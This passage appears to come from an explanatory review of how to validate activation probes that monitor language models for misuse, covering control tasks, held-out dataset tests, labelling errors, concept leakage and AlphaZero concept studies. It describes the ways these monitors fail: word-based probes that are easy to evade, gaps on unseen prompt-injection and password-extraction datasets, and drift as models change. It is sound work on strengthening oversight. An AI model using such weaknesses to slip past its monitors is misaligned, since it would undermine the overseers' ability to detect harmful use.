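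Once the labels are reasonably stable, the developer can test the detector. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a small training set by memorising it, and language model researchers worried early on that their probes were doing something like this. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure it.

Their probes predicted whether each word in a sentence was a noun, a verb and so on, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Nothing about the language would help a probe guess these labels. It could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising the label that went with it. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

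selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural-network probe | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network is not meaningfully better than the linear probe, and it learns meaningless labels almost as well as it learns grammar. Its 97.3% score is therefore much weaker evidence about what the activations contain.

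Selectivity can also change which layer of the model looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer. The most accurate layer isn't always the best choice for a misuse probe, because a probe that depended on particular words would be easy to evade by choosing other words.

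Critics accept the need for a baseline but object to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, so the task doesn't resemble language and rewards pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74.5% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. Activations contain each word's identity, which is all a probe needs to look up a memorised label.

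Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a check on whether high accuracy reflects the model or the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state came. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 of the real probes in the main analysis beat their controls. A control like this tests for one shortcut, and researchers have to suspect that shortcut before they can design the control.

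Some controls are too easy to pass. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained their ambition and envy probes on random labels, then tested them on the true ones, and accuracy fell to about 50%. That would have happened however much the probes had memorised, because random labels contain no information about the true ones. Their other check is better evidence against memorisation. They compressed the activations until the ambition probe had only 80 weights instead of 4,096, so it could memorise little. Its accuracy in the last layer of Llama-3-8B fell only from 92% to 88%.

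### Tests on unfamiliar cases

A probe can pass a control task without having learned the right concept. One that detected chemistry instead of chemical weapons would pass easily, because the activations do contain information about chemistry. Hard negatives test for this mistake. They need a separate score, since the Gemini probe flagged them at nearly ten times the rate of ordinary prompts. The test should use the same threshold as the running monitor, because a new threshold chosen to suit the hard negatives wouldn't show how many of them the monitor would block.

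Even hard negatives can mislead if they come from the same source as the training examples, because prompts from one source tend to share a style, a format or a length. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this matters for probes that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content and instructions hidden in emails to hijack an AI agent. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. In the usual test, the probe is trained on some prompts from every dataset and tested on the rest. Fomin compared this with training the probe on all but one dataset and testing it on the one left out, repeated for each dataset.

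The comparison uses AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training, so the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points between the two tests.

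Accuracy on individual datasets fell by very different amounts:

| Dataset | Usual test | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (half malicious) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Enron (ordinary office emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard (30% malicious) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use somewhat different samples, so the differences between them are approximate. But the false positive rate on the Enron emails, which are all harmless, rose alarmingly, from under 1% when the probe had trained on similar emails to about 17% when it hadn't. On another harmless dataset, of general questions and requests, the rate was 0.4% even when that dataset was left out of training. A developer who quoted one overall false positive rate would be averaging over differences this large.

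The failures also depended on the model. When trained without a dataset of hijacking attempts, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of those attempts, and a probe on a small Qwen model detected none.

One likely cause of the gap is that 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was enough to get the label right. Fomin trained another classifier on the same activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time. Recognising the dataset can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was also large for datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts. Removing the 14 most suspicious features from a related classifier hardly changed its AUC, so Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies failed to close it. One removed the information that best identified the datasets and made the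 probe slightly worse, which suggests that some of that information also helps to detect attacks.

The same thing could easily happen with expert-written data. If specialists write all the dangerous prompts and the harmless ones come from user traffic, a probe can learn to tell specialists' writing from users' writing. Having the same specialists supply the hard negatives, as Google DeepMind did, makes that shortcut less useful.

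Leaving out datasets doesn't simulate an attacker who is trying to get past the monitor, as Fomin acknowledges. It can also understate the problem if the datasets resemble one another, for example because the same language model wrote them all. Abdelwahab and colleagues warn that this may apply to their own results, because one model with one set of instructions wrote both their training and test sentences.

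### When the labels are wrong

All these tests treat the labels as correct. Labelling mistakes distort the results most when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose a test set has 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and the labellers find all 100 but also mark 1% of the harmless prompts (99) as harmful. A perfect monitor would flag only the 100 harmful prompts, so it would appear to miss 99 of the 199 prompts labelled harmful, or about half.

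A monitor that had learned the labellers' mistakes from its training data would flag all 199 prompts. It would get a perfect score on these labels, far above the better monitor's score, even though half its flags would be false alarms.

Developers often ask experts to recheck prompts where the monitor and the label disagree. This would uncover all 99 mistakes in the perfect monitor's results but none in the other monitor's, because the other monitor never disagrees with the labels. Rechecking only the disagreements also tends to raise the measured accuracy, since any correction favours the monitor and nobody looks at the cases where both were wrong. To find those, experts have to recheck some of the cases where the two agree.

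### Named concepts that carry something else

In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described concept bottleneck models, which first estimate concepts that people have named and then base their decision on those estimates alone, so that an expert can inspect the steps. For example, a model might estimate from a knee X-ray whether there are bone spurs, and use that and similar estimates to judge how bad the arthritis is. If a doctor corrects a mistake about the bone spurs, the model's judgement of the arthritis changes too.

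This works only if the estimate for "bone spurs" reflects nothing but bone spurs. In 2021 Mahinpei and colleagues warned that it may also carry other information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the model gives bone spurs a probability of 0.95 when the joint is also badly worn and 0.85 when it isn't. A doctor would read both numbers as "yes", but the second stage can learn to treat anything above 0.9 as a sign of severe arthritis. If the doctor then changes 0.85 to 1 to confirm the bone spurs, she unintentionally makes the model predict severe arthritis.

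Rounding each estimate to yes or no prevents this but discards the model's uncertainty. A pattern of answers across many concepts can also still carry unintended information. Accuracy tests may not reveal leakage, because the extra information often makes the final decision more accurate.

GAVEL also combines small named concepts, but people write its rules, so it has no trained second stage that could learn to exploit such differences. Its individual detectors could still respond to the wrong thing. For example, if most of the training sentences for "create content" were cheerful, the detector might respond partly to cheerfulness, and an expert reading the rule could not tell.

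### Does the model have the expert's concept?

A probe can work well only if the model's activations contain something close to the expert's concept. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge that people and machines share from knowledge that only one of them has. If only people have the expert's concept, a simple probe may fail to detect it, however well the expert defines it.

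Chess provides some encouraging evidence that models can share human concepts. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes to detect concepts that human players use, such as whether a player is in check or can capture the opponent's queen. They recovered many of them, at least in part. Language models learn from human writing, so they seem even more likely to share human concepts, although specialists may have written little about the distinctions that matter most in biosecurity.

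A probe can also recover a concept that is only similar to the human one. McGrath and colleagues trained a probe on AlphaZero's network to reproduce the score that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, gives each position, and examined the probe's largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe scored White higher than Stockfish did, Black was about to lose its queen in an exchange. The researchers think that AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead, whereas Stockfish does this in another part of its program. The errors therefore reflect a consistent difference between two ways of judging who is winning rather than noise, which an average accuracy figure would not have revealed.

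Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't. They searched its activations for patterns that distinguished the moves it chose from worse alternatives, and kept only those that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero learn. This ruled out 97.6% of the patterns. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because they were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human ones.

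Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

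This study is small and had no comparison group that studied unrelated solutions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. But it suggests that a model can have useful concepts that the best human experts lack, and that people can learn something of these concepts from examples. The researchers found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them, and knowledge engineers had much the same trouble with human experts.

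A model might recognise a route to serious harm that no specialist has thought of, and a monitor could miss it because no specialist's labels cover it.

The match between human and machine concepts can change during training. McGrath and colleagues repeated their tests at many points in AlphaZero's training and found that its internal representation of threats became more similar to Stockfish's at first, then less similar as AlphaZero grew stronger. A monitored model may likewise change in ways that stop a detector from working.
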